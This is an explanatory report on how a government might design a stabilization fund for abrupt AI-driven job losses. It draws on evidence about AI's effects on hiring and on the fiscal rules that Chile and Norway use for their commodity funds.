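# Designing a Stabilization Fund for Sudden Job Losses Caused by AI

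## What a stabilization fund is and what a sudden loss of jobs to AI would mean

A stabilization fund is a reserve of public money that a government builds up in good years and draws down in bad ones, under a rule it adopts in advance. Most such funds belong to countries that export oil or metals, such as Chile, which keeps one for its copper income. These countries' revenue rises and falls with world prices they cannot control, and the fund keeps those swings from disrupting spending on schools and hospitals.

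No government has set up a stabilization fund for job losses caused by artificial intelligence. Such a fund would collect money while AI raises output and most people still have work, then pay it out if many of them lose their jobs in a short time. It is unclear whether a fund design made for changes in copper prices would suit a labor market.

### The parts of a fund, and its near relatives

A working fund has four parts. The *deposit rule* sets when money goes in, how much, and who pays it. The *trigger* is a measured threshold that starts or stops payments automatically. The *payout rule* sets who receives money once payments start, how much, and for how long. The *reserve size* is the sum the fund aims to hold before a crisis, usually a share of total wages or of GDP (the value of everything a country produces in a year).

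Suppose, for example, that employers pay 0.2 percent of wages into a fund in every year when unemployment is below 5 percent. Payouts begin when unemployment has risen by a full percentage point within twelve months. Anyone whose ordinary unemployment benefits run out then gets another 26 weeks, and the fund aims to hold 1 percent of GDP. Wages are a little under half of US GDP, so deposits would come to roughly 0.09 percent of GDP a year and take more than ten years to fill the fund. If the job losses came after three years, the fund would hold only about a quarter of its target and might not cover the promised benefits.

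Governments run several other arrangements that resemble a stabilization fund. One is a *savings fund*, which has no end date because the government spends only about as much as the fund earns and leaves the capital alone. The best-known example is Norway's oil fund, formally the Government Pension Fund Global. A stabilization fund is meant to be spent, and if nobody ever drew on it, it would have been either too big or too hard to use.

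A *social-insurance trust fund* holds the contributions that pay for a benefit the law already promises. In the United States, the Unemployment Trust Fund holds the payroll taxes that employers pay for unemployment insurance (UI), the temporary benefit that states provide to people who lose a job. If a state's account runs out of money in a recession, the state borrows from the federal government and keeps paying benefits. The balance affects the state's debts, and later its employers' tax rates, but not the size of anyone's benefit check.

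A *state rainy day fund* is a general budget reserve that legislators may vote to spend. Texas has a large one, confusingly named the Economic Stabilization Fund. Its deposit rule is a formula that gives it part of the state's oil and gas taxes, and its size is capped. It has no trigger, because the money comes out only when enough legislators vote for it.

An *automatic stabilizer* is a tax or benefit that changes with the economy without a new law, rather than a pot of money. When a worker's pay falls, for example, her federal income tax falls by a larger proportion. Unemployment insurance (UI) is also an automatic stabilizer because claims rise as people lose jobs. Its trust fund only holds some of the money. Any AI fund in the United States would therefore be added to a system that already pays people who lose their jobs, and its designers would have to explain what it contributes.

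### Why governments spend in booms and cut in slumps

Fiscal policy is *procyclical* when a government spends more or taxes less in a boom and does the reverse in a slump, and *countercyclical* when it does the opposite. Standard advice favors countercyclical policy, but many governments follow procyclical policies, which can happen even when policymakers act sensibly.

A state might collect $10 billion in an ordinary year, $11 billion in a boom and $9 billion in a slump. Like nearly all US states, it must balance its budget every year. In the boom, teachers want a raise, taxpayers want a cut, and a legislator who proposes saving the extra billion has no benefit to point to at the next election. No one can be sure the extra revenue is temporary, and if it is permanent, saving it would be a mistake. So the state spends the money, hiring more teachers. Two years later, a slump leaves it $2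 billion short of its commitments, just as residents are losing jobs and claiming benefits. It lays off the teachers it hired, which makes the slump worse. National governments can borrow to get through a slump, but lenders to poorer countries tend to lend freely in booms and pull back in slumps, so the same pattern appears there.

With a deposit rule, the extra billion goes into a fund during the boom and comes out in the slump, and the state spends $10 billion every year. This works only because the slump ends. The *persistence* of a shock, written ρ, is the share of it that remains after a year, from 0 (gone) to 1 (permanent). A fund can carry a government through a shock with a low ρ, but when ρ is close to 1, it can only delay permanent tax increases or spending cuts.

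### What would make an AI shock abrupt

A copper exporter can measure a shock by the price of copper, but job losses are harder to measure. The *unemployment rate* is the share of the labor force that is out of work, and the labor force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. The rate therefore leaves out jobless people who have stopped looking. When people stop looking, *labor force participation* falls, because it measures the labor force as a share of the adult population.

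Suppose that out of 100 adults, 60 work and 3 are looking for work. The unemployment rate is 3 out of 63, or 4.8 percent, and the participation rate is 63 percent. If AI then takes over the work of two of the 60 and both look for new jobs, unemployment rises to 7.9 percent. If both give up looking, the economy has lost the same two jobs, but unemployment rises only to 4.9 percent and participation falls to 61 percent.

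*Displacement* means that workers lose jobs, or are not hired, because AI does the work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the word more narrowly, for people who lost a job because their employer closed, moved, ran short of work or abolished the position. That definition would leave out most of the effects researchers have found so far.

An AI shock is *abrupt* when it is both fast and broad. A natural way to judge its speed is to compare it with the rate at which people leave work voluntarily. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) projected yearly retirement rates for ten broad US sectors up to 2040. In some sectors and years before 2032 the rate is above 3 percent, with education and health the highest. An occupation that shrinks by 3 percent a year could in principle do so without layoffs if employers replaced nobody who retired, though young people who would otherwise have taken those jobs would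 lose out. If the occupation shrinks much faster than that, layoffs begin, even allowing for people who quit.

The breadth of job losses matters because displaced workers usually move into similar occupations. A bookkeeper whose job disappears can become an office administrator if offices are still hiring administrators. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, describes AI as automating tasks in many occupations at once, which would close off those similar jobs too.

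Two published figures show the difference. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey report, estimated that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations (range six to 16 million) may need to move to new jobs over the next decade. That is about 1.1 million a year in a workforce of some 160 million. The report found that new jobs could outnumber the automated ones, but that only about one in seven of these workers could make the move with little or no retraining. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reported on three levels of disruption that Anthropic had outlined for the US job market. Its headline figure, a scenario rather than a forecast, was one in five white-collar jobs in four years. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) put the core white-collar sectors at 20 percent of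 US employment, or about 32 million jobs, so a fifth of them would be 6.4 million, or 1.6 million a year.

The annual figures, 1.1 million and 1.6 million, are fairly close. But the McKinsey figure spreads the moves over the whole economy while other jobs grow, and the scenario removes more than 5 percent of jobs a year from one group of related occupations. Retirements at 3 percent a year would cover about 12 of the 20 percentage points, and only if employers hired nobody for four years.

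A sudden shock can be temporary or permanent, and Anthropic treats these as different problems. The government can withdraw support as the labor market recovers from a temporary shock, but a lasting fall in the demand for human labor calls for a more permanent response.

### What has happened so far

AI has not caused mass unemployment. Researchers have found signs of smaller effects, mostly on young people, but disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

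The most detailed US evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, at a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help automate, and compares employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Employment rose by about 6 percent in the whole sample and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the paper reports no economy-wide displacement.

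Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The ratio of 0.89 to 1.10 is 0.81, which gives the headline finding that employment of young workers in exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed jobs. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier on the same measure. The 19 percent is a difference between the two groups, not a fall in employment. If some would-be programmers took jobs in less exposed occupations instead, they widened the gap by lowering employment in the first group and raising it in the second.

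The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing jobs. It is concentrated where people use AI to do a task for them. Where AI mostly assists the worker, employment is flat or rising.

Brynjolfsson and his coauthors describe these patterns without claiming to prove their cause. Some of the divergence between exposed and unexposed occupations predates ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Their sample also overrepresents large firms. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version, accepted that young workers in these fields are struggling but called the AI explanation flawed. According to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, the economists Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied 243 million hires in four English-speaking countries from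 2017 to 2025 and found that the AI effect on junior hiring largely disappears once they separate it from the effect of working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their gap remains after they control for remote work.

That disagreement will be hard to settle, because the jobs a language model can do are largely the jobs people can do from home. Interest rates are easier to discount as the whole explanation, since the gap kept widening long after they peaked. Government records partly support the payroll findings. *You're (not) Hired*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that higher AI exposure goes with fewer early-career jobs and fewer hires across most sectors, and that hiring dropped right after ChatGPT appeared, though some trends in these records had also shifted earlier, around the start of the pandemic. The hiring rate, which is hires divided by workers,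 had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because there were fewer workers.

Other researchers compare employment with its old trend and get larger numbers. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported on a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had stayed on its 2005–19 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while other employment grew by 4.4 million. The rest of the gap is expected growth that did not happen. The researchers name higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring as possible causes besides AI.

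The number of "missing" jobs depends a good deal on the baseline. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon used a different group of office sectors and found a shortfall of about 3 million, or 8 percent, which he would cut to 2 million to be cautious. Levanon is the chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, so the differing estimates do not come from rival camps. Axios noted in February 2026 that employment in these sectors began to fall long before AI threatened wider losses, and that their output kept growing while they cut jobs.

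Signs that AI is affecting jobs are fainter outside the United States. The French Treasury's (DG Trésor) *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concluded that existing studies cannot yet determine the total effect. It noted an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers that could be linked to AI, and that firms sometimes blame AI for layoffs they make for other reasons.

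Statistics Canada has found little effect of AI on employment. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. They could not separate AI's effect from those of post-pandemic adjustment, rapid population change or trade tensions with the United States. A newer Statistics Canada study, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* in November 2026, reached a similar conclusion about young people, whose hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure. The Bank of Canada does see a higher risk of unemployment in exposed occupations since 2019. It attributes the rise to unemployed people taking longer to find work, and finds that layoffs and resignations are about equal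 across more and less exposed jobs.

Where researchers do find an effect, it comes through hiring and has built up over several years, not as an abrupt shock. Unemployment insurance handles this kind of displacement badly, because a graduate who was never hired has not lost a job and generally cannot claim benefits.

Forecasts do little to show whether the slow pattern will hold. The economic models that Anthropic cites range from modest productivity growth to a doubling of output with a collapse in wages, and the company says it cannot forecast AI capabilities with confidence even a few years ahead. Employers' expectations are milder. Genre and Parpais surveyed some 7,000 French firms for the Banque de France in early 2026 and found that firms expect a moderately negative effect on employment over three years.

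GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a review of six recent bills by an AI policy institute, describes two resulting risks. The government could overreact and waste resources, or underprepare and leave workers without support. A fund would make overreacting less wasteful than most programs would, because the government would still have the money if the shock never came, although the people who paid it in would have gone without it in the meantime.

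## How Chile and Norway decide what to spend

Chile and Norway use different methods to decide how much of their commodity income to spend each year. Chile's government estimates what it would collect in a normal year and ties its spending to that figure, while Norway's government spends roughly what its savings fund earns. A fund for job losses would have to use one of these methods or combine them, and both have been in use long enough for their flaws to be visible.

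### Chile's structural balance

Since the early 2000s Chile has run its budget by the *structural balance*, which is the balance the government would have if the economy and the copper price were at their normal levels. In simplified form:

*structural balance = actual balance − cyclical tax revenue − copper revenue above the reference price*

*Cyclical tax revenue* is revenue the government collects only because the economy is above its trend. In a slump it is negative, so subtracting it improves the balance. The *reference price* is the average copper price that a panel of experts expects over the next ten years.

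The finance ministry's current version of the formula, in Ministerio de Hacienda's *Aprueba metodología, procedimiento y publicación del cálculo del Balance Estructural* (2026), corrects five kinds of revenue separately: ordinary taxes, health contributions, payments from the state copper company Codelco, taxes on large private copper mines, and lithium income. For each copper item, the part to subtract is

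*R × (1 − (reference price ÷ actual price)^e)*

where *R* is the revenue collected and *e* is its elasticity, roughly the percentage by which that revenue moves when the copper price moves by 1 percent.

In July 2026 the government expected copper to average 590 US cents a pound over the year, while that year's budget used a reference price of 438. If *e* were 1, 26 of every 100 pesos of copper revenue would be windfall and 74 would be normal income. The true windfall is probably larger, because much of this revenue depends on profits. A mine with costs of 300 cents a pound makes a profit of 138 cents at the reference price and 290 at the expected price, so its profit more than doubles when the price rises by 35 percent. With *e* at 1.5, the windfall would be 36 pesos.

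The ministry treats taxes in the same way, using trend output instead of the reference price and a separate elasticity for each kind of tax. The rule for lithium is cruder and needs no forecast. Lithium income above its average share of GDP over the previous seven years counts as windfall. The rule is cautious because it makes no correction when income falls below that average.

The July projection for 2026 shows how these parts work together. The figures come from *Claves del Informe de Finanzas Públicas de segundo trimestre* (2026), an analysis by the public policy center of Chile's Universidad San Sebastián.

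| 2026 projection | Trillion pesos | Percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Actual revenue | 79.69 | 21.9 |
| Spending | 86.94 | 23.9 |
| Actual balance | −7.25 | −2.0 |
| Cyclical revenue (copper, lithium and taxes together) | 2.22 | 0.6 |
| Structural revenue | 77.47 | 21.3 |
| Structural balance | −9.47 | −2.6 |

To write a budget, the government reverses this calculation. It sets a target for the structural balance, here a deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP, and adds the permitted deficit to structural revenue. That gives a spending ceiling of 77.47 + 9.47 = 86.94 trillion pesos. If copper prices and the economy fell back to normal and the 2.22 trillion windfall disappeared, the ceiling would stay the same and the actual deficit would grow to 9.47 trillion. If the windfall doubled, the deficit would shrink to 5.03 trillion. Either way, the change affects how much the government borrows or saves,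 while schools and hospitals get the same money.

The rule therefore keeps spending steady through a slump, but the government can increase it only by loosening its target.

### Who decides what is normal

All of this depends on two numbers that nobody can observe, the normal copper price and the normal level of output. Chile asks outside experts to estimate both, because a finance minister who wanted to spend more could assume that they are high.

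Chile has two panels, one for copper and one for the trend of GDP outside mining. The copper panel dates from 2002, according to Plusmining (2025), a consultancy with a member on it. Under the 2026 decree, each panel should have at least 20 members, who work unpaid and in their own names for up to six years in a row. Ministers, legislators, mayors and most public employees cannot serve. The minister fills vacancies from a list drawn up by the Autonomous Fiscal Council, an independent watchdog created in 2019. Before removing a member, the minister must give reasons and ask the council's opinion. A record of large forecasting errors can count as a reason.

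Chile's budget office, Dipres, publishes every forecast behind its reference copper price. Dipres' *Acta Resultados del Comité Consultivo del Precio de Referencia del Cobre 2026* (2026) records the most recent round, in which 24 experts each forecast the price for every year from 2027 to 2036. Dipres averaged each expert's ten forecasts, dropped the highest and lowest of the 24 averages, and rounded the mean of the other 22 to get 537 cents a pound. Dropping the extremes changed the result by only about a cent this time, but it prevents any one expert from moving the reference price far with an extreme forecast.

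The GDP panel works less transparently. Its members send projections, and the ministry runs them through a statistical filter that separates the trend from the cycle. According to El Mostrador's *Presupuesto 2027* (2026), this gave a figure of 2.6 percent for non-mining GDP in the 2027 budget. The ministry calculates the structural balance at least seven times for each budget year, first when it drafts the budget and then as data come in. It generally has to keep the panels' original numbers, though it can call an extra round if something large happens. The fiscal council then gives a nonbinding opinion.

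The best-known argument for the panels comes from the Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel. *A Solution to Fiscal Procyclicality* (Frankel, 2011) compared official budget and growth forecasts with what later happened in 33 countries. The forecasts were too optimistic on average. The bias was larger in longer-range forecasts and at the extremes of the business cycle, especially in booms. Optimism does the most harm in a boom because a government that takes the boom for the new normal has no reason to save.

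Frankel found that European governments subject to the European Union's deficit limits made more optimistic forecasts than others. This is probably because a limit on the forecast deficit gives a government a reason to shade the forecast, which is easier than cutting spending. Chile's official forecasts, by contrast, were not too optimistic on average. Frankel concluded that the rule alone did not explain Chile's surpluses in good years, and mainly credited its use of independent panels to judge how far copper prices and GDP had moved from their long-run averages.

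The argument about incentives is persuasive, but the evidence from Chile is limited. It covers one country over about a decade, when copper prices rose further than almost anyone had predicted, so a forecaster who was merely slow to adjust would have looked prudent.

The 2026 round is a harder test because the panel has to make its judgment during a boom. Cochilco's *La Rueda* (2026), a bulletin of the state copper commission, reports that the copper price averaged 604 cents a pound from January to early September, up from 431 in the same months of 2025. The reference price rose from 438 cents to 537, or 23 percent, in one year. Experts consulted for Alonso's *Cobre, “el salvavidas” de Jorge Quiroz* (2026), a newspaper report, estimated that this increase alone added about $2 billion to structural revenue, which the government may spend without breaking the rule.

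The panel may be right that electric cars, power grids and AI data centers have raised the price of copper for good, as several members argued. But one member put the average price since 1960 at about 370 cents in 2027 dollars, well below any of the 24 forecasts. Frankel found that real copper prices return to their average in the long run, and that people are slow to see this.

The panel members disagree even about whether the price will rise or fall. One expects it to fall from 646 cents in 2027 to 359 by 2036, while another expects it to rise from 465 to 644. Their ten-year averages, 484 and 522, are fairly close, so the published reference price does not show how much their forecasts differ. Panels take the decision away from a minister with an election to win, but their members do not know future prices either, and in a long boom independent experts may raise their forecasts along with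 everyone else.

### Filling and emptying the stabilization fund

When Chile's government has a surplus, the money goes to two funds. The Fiscal Responsibility Law of 2006 gave priority to the *Pension Reserve Fund*, which helps pay for state-guaranteed pensions. That fund received at least 0.2 percent of GDP a year, rising with the surplus to a maximum of 0.5 percent. The rest of the surplus went mainly to the *Economic and Social Stabilization Fund*. The government could also choose to add money, for example by selling assets or borrowing.

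The deposit rules use the actual surplus, not the structural one. With an actual surplus of 3 percent of GDP, the pension fund would get 0.5 percent and up to 2.5 percent would be left for stabilization. A surplus of 0.4 percent would all go to the pension fund. In a deficit year, the pension fund would still receive its minimum, and the law would require no deposit in the stabilization fund.

The stabilization fund received its first deposit in March 2007, when copper cost about four times as much as in 2003. It took in about $13 billion that year and $5 billion in 2008. The government mostly resisted heavy pressure to spend the money, and by the end of 2008 the fund held about $20 billion, more than a tenth of Chile's GDP.

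Then the copper price collapsed in the global financial crisis. In January 2009 the government announced a stimulus of $4 billion, close to 3 percent of GDP, which included public works and cash for poorer families. Over the year it drew about $9.3 billion from the fund to pay for the stimulus and replace lost revenue. The rule would not have permitted the stimulus at the old target, so the government lowered its structural balance target from a small surplus to zero. Chile could spend more in the slump without having to borrow because it had saved during the boom.

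Chile withdrew most of the remaining money during the pandemic. Dipres' *Informe Ejecutivo Mensual a Mayo de 2026* (2026) lists the fund's movements since the start of 2020, when it held $12.2 billion.

| Billion US dollars | Deposits | Withdrawals | Value at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0 | 4.09 | 8.96 |
| 2021 | 0 | 6.20 | 2.46 |
| 2022 | 6.00 | 0 | 7.51 |
| 2023 | 0 | 1.64 | 6.03 |
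| 2024 | 0 | 2.41 | 3.62 |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 3.89 |
| January–May 2026 | 0 | 0 | 3.90 |

The withdrawals of 2020 and 2021 were the kind a stabilization fund is meant for. Those of 2023 and 2024 are harder to defend, since neither year was a crisis. They totaled about $4 billion, two-thirds of what the government had deposited in 2022.

The fund has received $27.8 billion in total and paid out $28.3 billion. Almost two-thirds of the deposits came in its first two years. All the money still in it is investment income. The fund has earned 1.67 percent a year in dollars since 2007, less than US inflation, because it holds mostly government bonds that it can sell quickly. An AI fund that might have to pay out within months would also need assets it can sell quickly, so its savings would lose some of their value to inflation too.

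### Why record copper prices have not refilled it

By mid-2026, copper was at a record price, but Chile's fund held about 1 percent of GDP and had received no deposits since 2022.

The immediate reason is that the government keeps missing its own targets. In 2023 it aimed for a structural deficit of 2.1 percent of GDP and ended with 2.7. In 2024 it aimed for 1.9 and ended with 3.3. For 2025 it first aimed for 1.1, loosened the target to 1.6, and ended with 3.7. The exception is 2022, the year of the last deposit. Emergency pandemic aid had ended, and the government ran a structural surplus of 0.5 percent after planning a deficit of 3.9 percent.

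The panels did not prevent this. According to USS, the misses came largely from forecasts of *actual* revenue, which the government makes itself, and this bears on Frankel's argument. The 2024 budget assumed revenue of 23.1 percent of GDP, but the government collected 21.9 percent. For 2025 it assumed 24.5 percent and collected 21.4 percent. Much of the error came from overestimating what a law against tax evasion would raise. The government had expected 0.73 percent of GDP from the law in 2026 and has since cut that estimate to 0.12 percent.

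The bias that Frankel found elsewhere also appeared in Chile, in the ministry's projection of actual revenue, the one large number that no panel sets. Nobody outside the ministry could stop it. The fiscal council checks how the ministry adjusts revenue for the cycle but, according to Consejo Fiscal Autónomo's *Informe semestral sobre el ejercicio de sus funciones y atribuciones* (2026), does not evaluate the methods used to project actual revenue. An AI fund would need outside control over every estimate that affects its deposits or payments, not only the most prominent one.

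The council thinks these misses reflect a structural position that has worsened persistently over two decades. It attributes the decline to Congress and successive governments writing spending into law based on tax forecasts that turned out too high. These laws are hard to undo, and extra copper revenue goes toward paying for them. The council compared the 2026 budget with the May forecast and found that expected copper revenue had risen by about $2.1 billion, while expected taxes from everyone else had fallen by about $4.8 billion. The extra copper revenue covered less than half of the shortfall and left nothing to save.

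The government that took office in March 2026 first planned to reach structural balance by 2030, but it dropped that goal on June 9. It now plans to go from a deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP in 2026 to one of 1.5 percent in 2030. Even this is ambitious, because spending already written into law exceeds what the targets allow in every year from 2027 to 2030, by 0.2 to 0.9 percent of GDP depending on the year and the scenario.

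The government also changed the formula, which lowered the projected structural deficit for 2026 from 3.7 percent of GDP to 2.8 percent without further spending cuts. There was a sound reason for the change, and the fiscal council had recommended a correction. Under the old method, a rise in the copper price could increase the amount subtracted by more than it increased government revenue, making the structural balance look worse. The change still came at a convenient time for the government, and the ministry writes the formula even though outsiders supply two of its inputs.

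The outlook had improved a little by October. Alonso's *Hacienda proyecta que déficit fiscal estructural 2026 será menor a la meta* (2026) reported a projected structural deficit of 2.3 percent for the year, better than the target, although the ministry now expected growth of only 0.7 percent. Later that month, the council still warned that structural revenue would not be enough to cover medium-term spending and meet the targets, according to Cooperativa's *CFA* (2026). The council estimated a more than 50 percent chance that public debt would exceed the government's prudent limit of 45 percent of GDP within three years.

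A high copper price refills the fund only if it produces a budget surplus, and a government with a structural deficit of 2 or 3 percent of GDP will usually have no surplus even in a very good year for copper. If Chile had balanced its structural budget in 2026, its cyclical revenue of 0.6 percent of GDP, about $2.5 billion, would have been an actual surplus. Under the 2006 order of payment, up to 0.5 percent of GDP would have gone to pensions, leaving about $450 million for stabilization. At that pace the fund would take about 18 years to return to its level at the start of 2020.

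One remedy would be to deposit the windfall itself, whatever the overall balance. Chile would have put about $2.5 billion into the fund in 2026 and borrowed that much more. Its net debt would be the same, but it would have more cash available in a crisis. The cost would be the difference between the interest on the debt and the return on the fund, which is likely to be large because the fund earns 1.67 percent. The Chilean Treasury's assets are now about 4 percent of GDP, and the International Monetary Fund has suggested 5 to 7 percent.

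Chile saved well only once, in a boom so large that it had trouble spending the proceeds. After the money ran down, governments had to choose each year between refilling the fund and spending on pensions, health care and public wages, and they usually chose the spending. If a fund for AI job losses were used up in a first wave of layoffs, its designers could not count on a later government to refill it from general revenue. They would need a source of money set aside by law, or a fund large enough for more than one shock.

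### Norway's fiscal rule

Norway does not need to estimate a normal oil price, because the state puts all of its net income from oil and gas into its savings fund, whatever the price. Parliament then passes a budget that would be in deficit without oil money, and a transfer from the fund covers the gap. Under a 2001 guideline known as the *fiscal rule*, that gap should over time equal the fund's expected real return, meaning its return after inflation, so that the fund keeps its purchasing power.

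In 2001 Norway's government estimated the fund's real return at 4 percent a year. It cut the estimate to 3 percent in February 2017, according to *The budgetary rule*, an encyclopedia entry. Interest rates had fallen around the world, so a fund that holds bonds as well as shares could no longer be expected to earn as much. The cut was easier to absorb because the fund had grown quickly and the government was by then spending only about 3 percent of it.

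The latest budget shows the rule at work. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) reported in October that the government proposes to use 608.4 billion kroner in 2027, which is 2.7 percent of the fund. Dividing one by the other puts the fund at about 22.5 trillion kroner, or between 22 and 23 trillion allowing for rounding. The rule then gives:

- At 3 percent, the government could spend about 676 billion kroner.
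- At the old 4 percent, it could spend about 901 billion.
- The proposal leaves about 68 billion unspent, roughly 1.5 percent of the GDP of mainland Norway, which is the economy without offshore oil and gas.

The one percentage point that the government took off in 2017 is therefore worth 225 billion kroner a year at the fund's present size.

Norway's government deliberately leaves a gap below the 3 percent limit. Oil & Gas 360's *Norway to boost spending from Its $2 trillion oil fund* (2025) explains that the limit applies on average over the business cycle, so a government can exceed it in bad years if it stays under it in good ones. The finance ministry wants spending clearly below 3 percent in good times to keep a buffer for crises, according to MojaNorwegia's *Norwegian government wants to amend the budget*. The government went over 3 percent in 2020, during the pandemic.

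Norway's way of measuring spending gives it further room in a recession. Budget documents such as the Norwegian Government's *Fiscal policy in 2026* use the *structural* non-oil deficit, which leaves out the effects of the business cycle. If a recession cut tax revenue by 40 billion kroner, the transfer from the fund would rise from 608 to 648 billion to cover the actual deficit, but the structural deficit would stay at 608 billion, or 2.7 percent of the fund's value. The fund therefore covers lost taxes and higher unemployment benefits automatically. If the government also wants a stimulus, it can spend the 68 billion it left unused below the limit, and more if it accepts exceeding the limit for a few years.

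A fall in the fund's value is a harder problem because it lowers the spending limit. Most of the fund is in shares, including those of the large AI companies. If the fund lost 10 percent of its value, the 608 billion would reach the 3 percent limit. If it lost 20 percent, it would be worth 18 trillion kroner and the limit would be 541 billion, so the government would be 68 billion over without spending more.

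Under the guideline, the government spreads the adjustment to a sharp change in the fund's value over several years. In this example it might trim 17 billion a year for four years, by which time the market may or may not have recovered. Jens Stoltenberg, who was prime minister when the rule came in and is now finance minister, has said that stock markets could take many years to recover from a crisis like that of 1973. A fall in the fund's value matters more than it used to, because the fund was due to pay for 26.8 percent of government spending in the 2026 budget.

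Norway's spending limit rises with share prices, whether or not the economy needs the money. Measured in 2026 prices, the structural non-oil deficit rose about 9 percent, from 531 billion kroner in 2025 to 579 billion in 2026, according to the Norwegian Government's *The Revised National Budget*. Some of the money was for Ukraine, and Norway could not time that spending to suit the business cycle. Total spending was still below the fund's expected return, so the rule would have allowed a good deal more, even though registered unemployment was about 2 percent and the economy had almost no slack. For 2027 the government has chosen to propose a budget that neither stimulates the economy nor slows it, which the rule does not require.

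### Two different guesses

Officials need an estimate of normal income to apply Chile's rule, and an estimate of what investments will earn over the coming decades to apply Norway's. (Norway's officials also have to judge what taxes would be in a normal year, but they never have to forecast the price of oil.) Both estimates can be badly wrong, and the mistakes have different effects.

Chile's government cannot spend any extra copper revenue that comes from prices above the reference price. If the panel raises the reference price, however, the government may spend all of the added revenue every year. When Norway's oil income rises by 100 kroner, its government may spend 3 kroner more each year from then on, whether or not the increase is a windfall. Norway can do without a price forecast because each price change commits it to very little.

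Suppose Chile's reference copper price of 537 cents proves too high and the old figure of 438 was right. Chile would have committed to spending about $2 billion a year without lasting revenue to fund it, and its stabilization fund could cover that for roughly two years. The error would be visible quite soon, first in the copper price and then in the public debt. Now suppose Norway's fund earns 2 percent a year instead of 3. The government would overspend by about 225 billion kroner a year, a far larger sum, and the fund would lose about 1 percent of its real value annually. After ten years it would still have 90 percent of its purchasing power. The mistake would be hard to detect, because a decade of poor returns could just as well be bad luck, but there would be plenty of time to correct it.

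Norway can tolerate errors because its fund is worth nearly five times its mainland GDP. Its rule lets the government spend 3 percent of the fund each year, which doesn't help a country that has no fund. To draw 1 percent of GDP a year under that rule, a country would first have to save a third of its GDP. Chile's method works from the first year, since it needs only a forecast and a government willing to spend less than it collects. An AI fund would begin in Chile's position, without large savings to draw on. Its designers would have to estimate normal employment or tax revenue while AI is changing both, which is harder than the forecast Chile asks of its copper panel.

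## How job losses from AI differ from a fall in commodity prices

Chile and Norway designed their rules for a shock in which a world price falls and the treasury receives less money. Job losses from AI would differ in six ways.

| | Fall in the copper price | Job losses from AI |
|---|---|---|
| How long the loss lasts | Years, though part of it usually reverses | Unknown, and possibly permanent for the workers |
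| Who loses income first | The treasury and the mines | Workers |
| National output | Falls or grows more slowly | May rise |
| What officials can observe | A public price, every trading day | No price, only surveys and payroll records |
| Past cycles to plan from | Several since 1960 | None, only loose parallels |
| Speed | Months | Slow so far, but could be fast |

Persistence comes first because it decides whether a reserve is the right tool at all.

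### How much of a loss a fund can absorb

Suppose a government's income falls by $10 billion this year and the loss then fades at a steady rate. If ρ, the share of the loss that remains from one year to the next, is 0.9, the government loses $9 billion next year, $8.1 billion the year after, and so on. It would rather make one modest, lasting spending cut than a deep cut that it later reverses. To find the size of the lasting cut, it can add up the whole loss and spread it evenly over all future years.

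Money in hand earns interest at a real rate *r*, so a loss next year counts for a little less than a loss today. In today's money, a loss that starts at *L* and fades at rate ρ adds up to

*L + Lρ ÷ (1 + r) + Lρ² ÷ (1 + r)² + … = L × (1 + r) ÷ (1 + r − ρ)*

A cut of *C* in this and every later year adds up to *C × (1 + r) ÷ r*. Setting the two sums equal gives

*C = L × r ÷ (1 + r − ρ)*

With a real interest rate of 3 percent and a first-year loss of $10 billion, the results are:

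| ρ | Time for half the loss to fade | Whole loss in today's money | Lasting cut in spending | First-year draw on the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 year | $19 billion | $0.6 billion (6 percent) | $9.4 billion |
| 0.9 | 6.6 years | $79 billion | $2.3 billion (23 percent) | $7.7 billion |
| 0.97 | 23 years | $172 billion | $5 billion (50 percent) | $5 billion |
| 1 | Never | $343 billion | $10 billion (100 percent) | Nothing |

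In *Open Economy Macroeconomics*, Uribe and Schmitt-Grohé (2017) derive the rule of thumb that a country should finance temporary shocks and adjust to permanent ones. They assume that the country can save and borrow at a fixed interest rate and wants to keep its consumption steady.

The required cut rises quickly as ρ approaches 1, and a government rarely knows ρ. If it thinks 0.5 and 1 are equally likely, it should average the two cuts, which gives 53 percent. It would be wrong to average the two values of ρ and use 0.75, which gives only 11 percent. Even a modest chance that the loss is permanent calls for a large initial adjustment.

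A loss can also keep growing, which seems quite likely if AI spreads from one occupation to the next. Suppose the loss is $10 billion in the first year and each later increase is half the one before, so that the loss reaches $15 billion, then $17.5 billion, and eventually settles at $20 billion. Under Uribe and Schmitt-Grohé's version of the formula for this case, the government should cut spending by $19.4 billion at once. It would then pay $9.4 billion into its fund in the first year, when the pressure to pay money out would be strongest.

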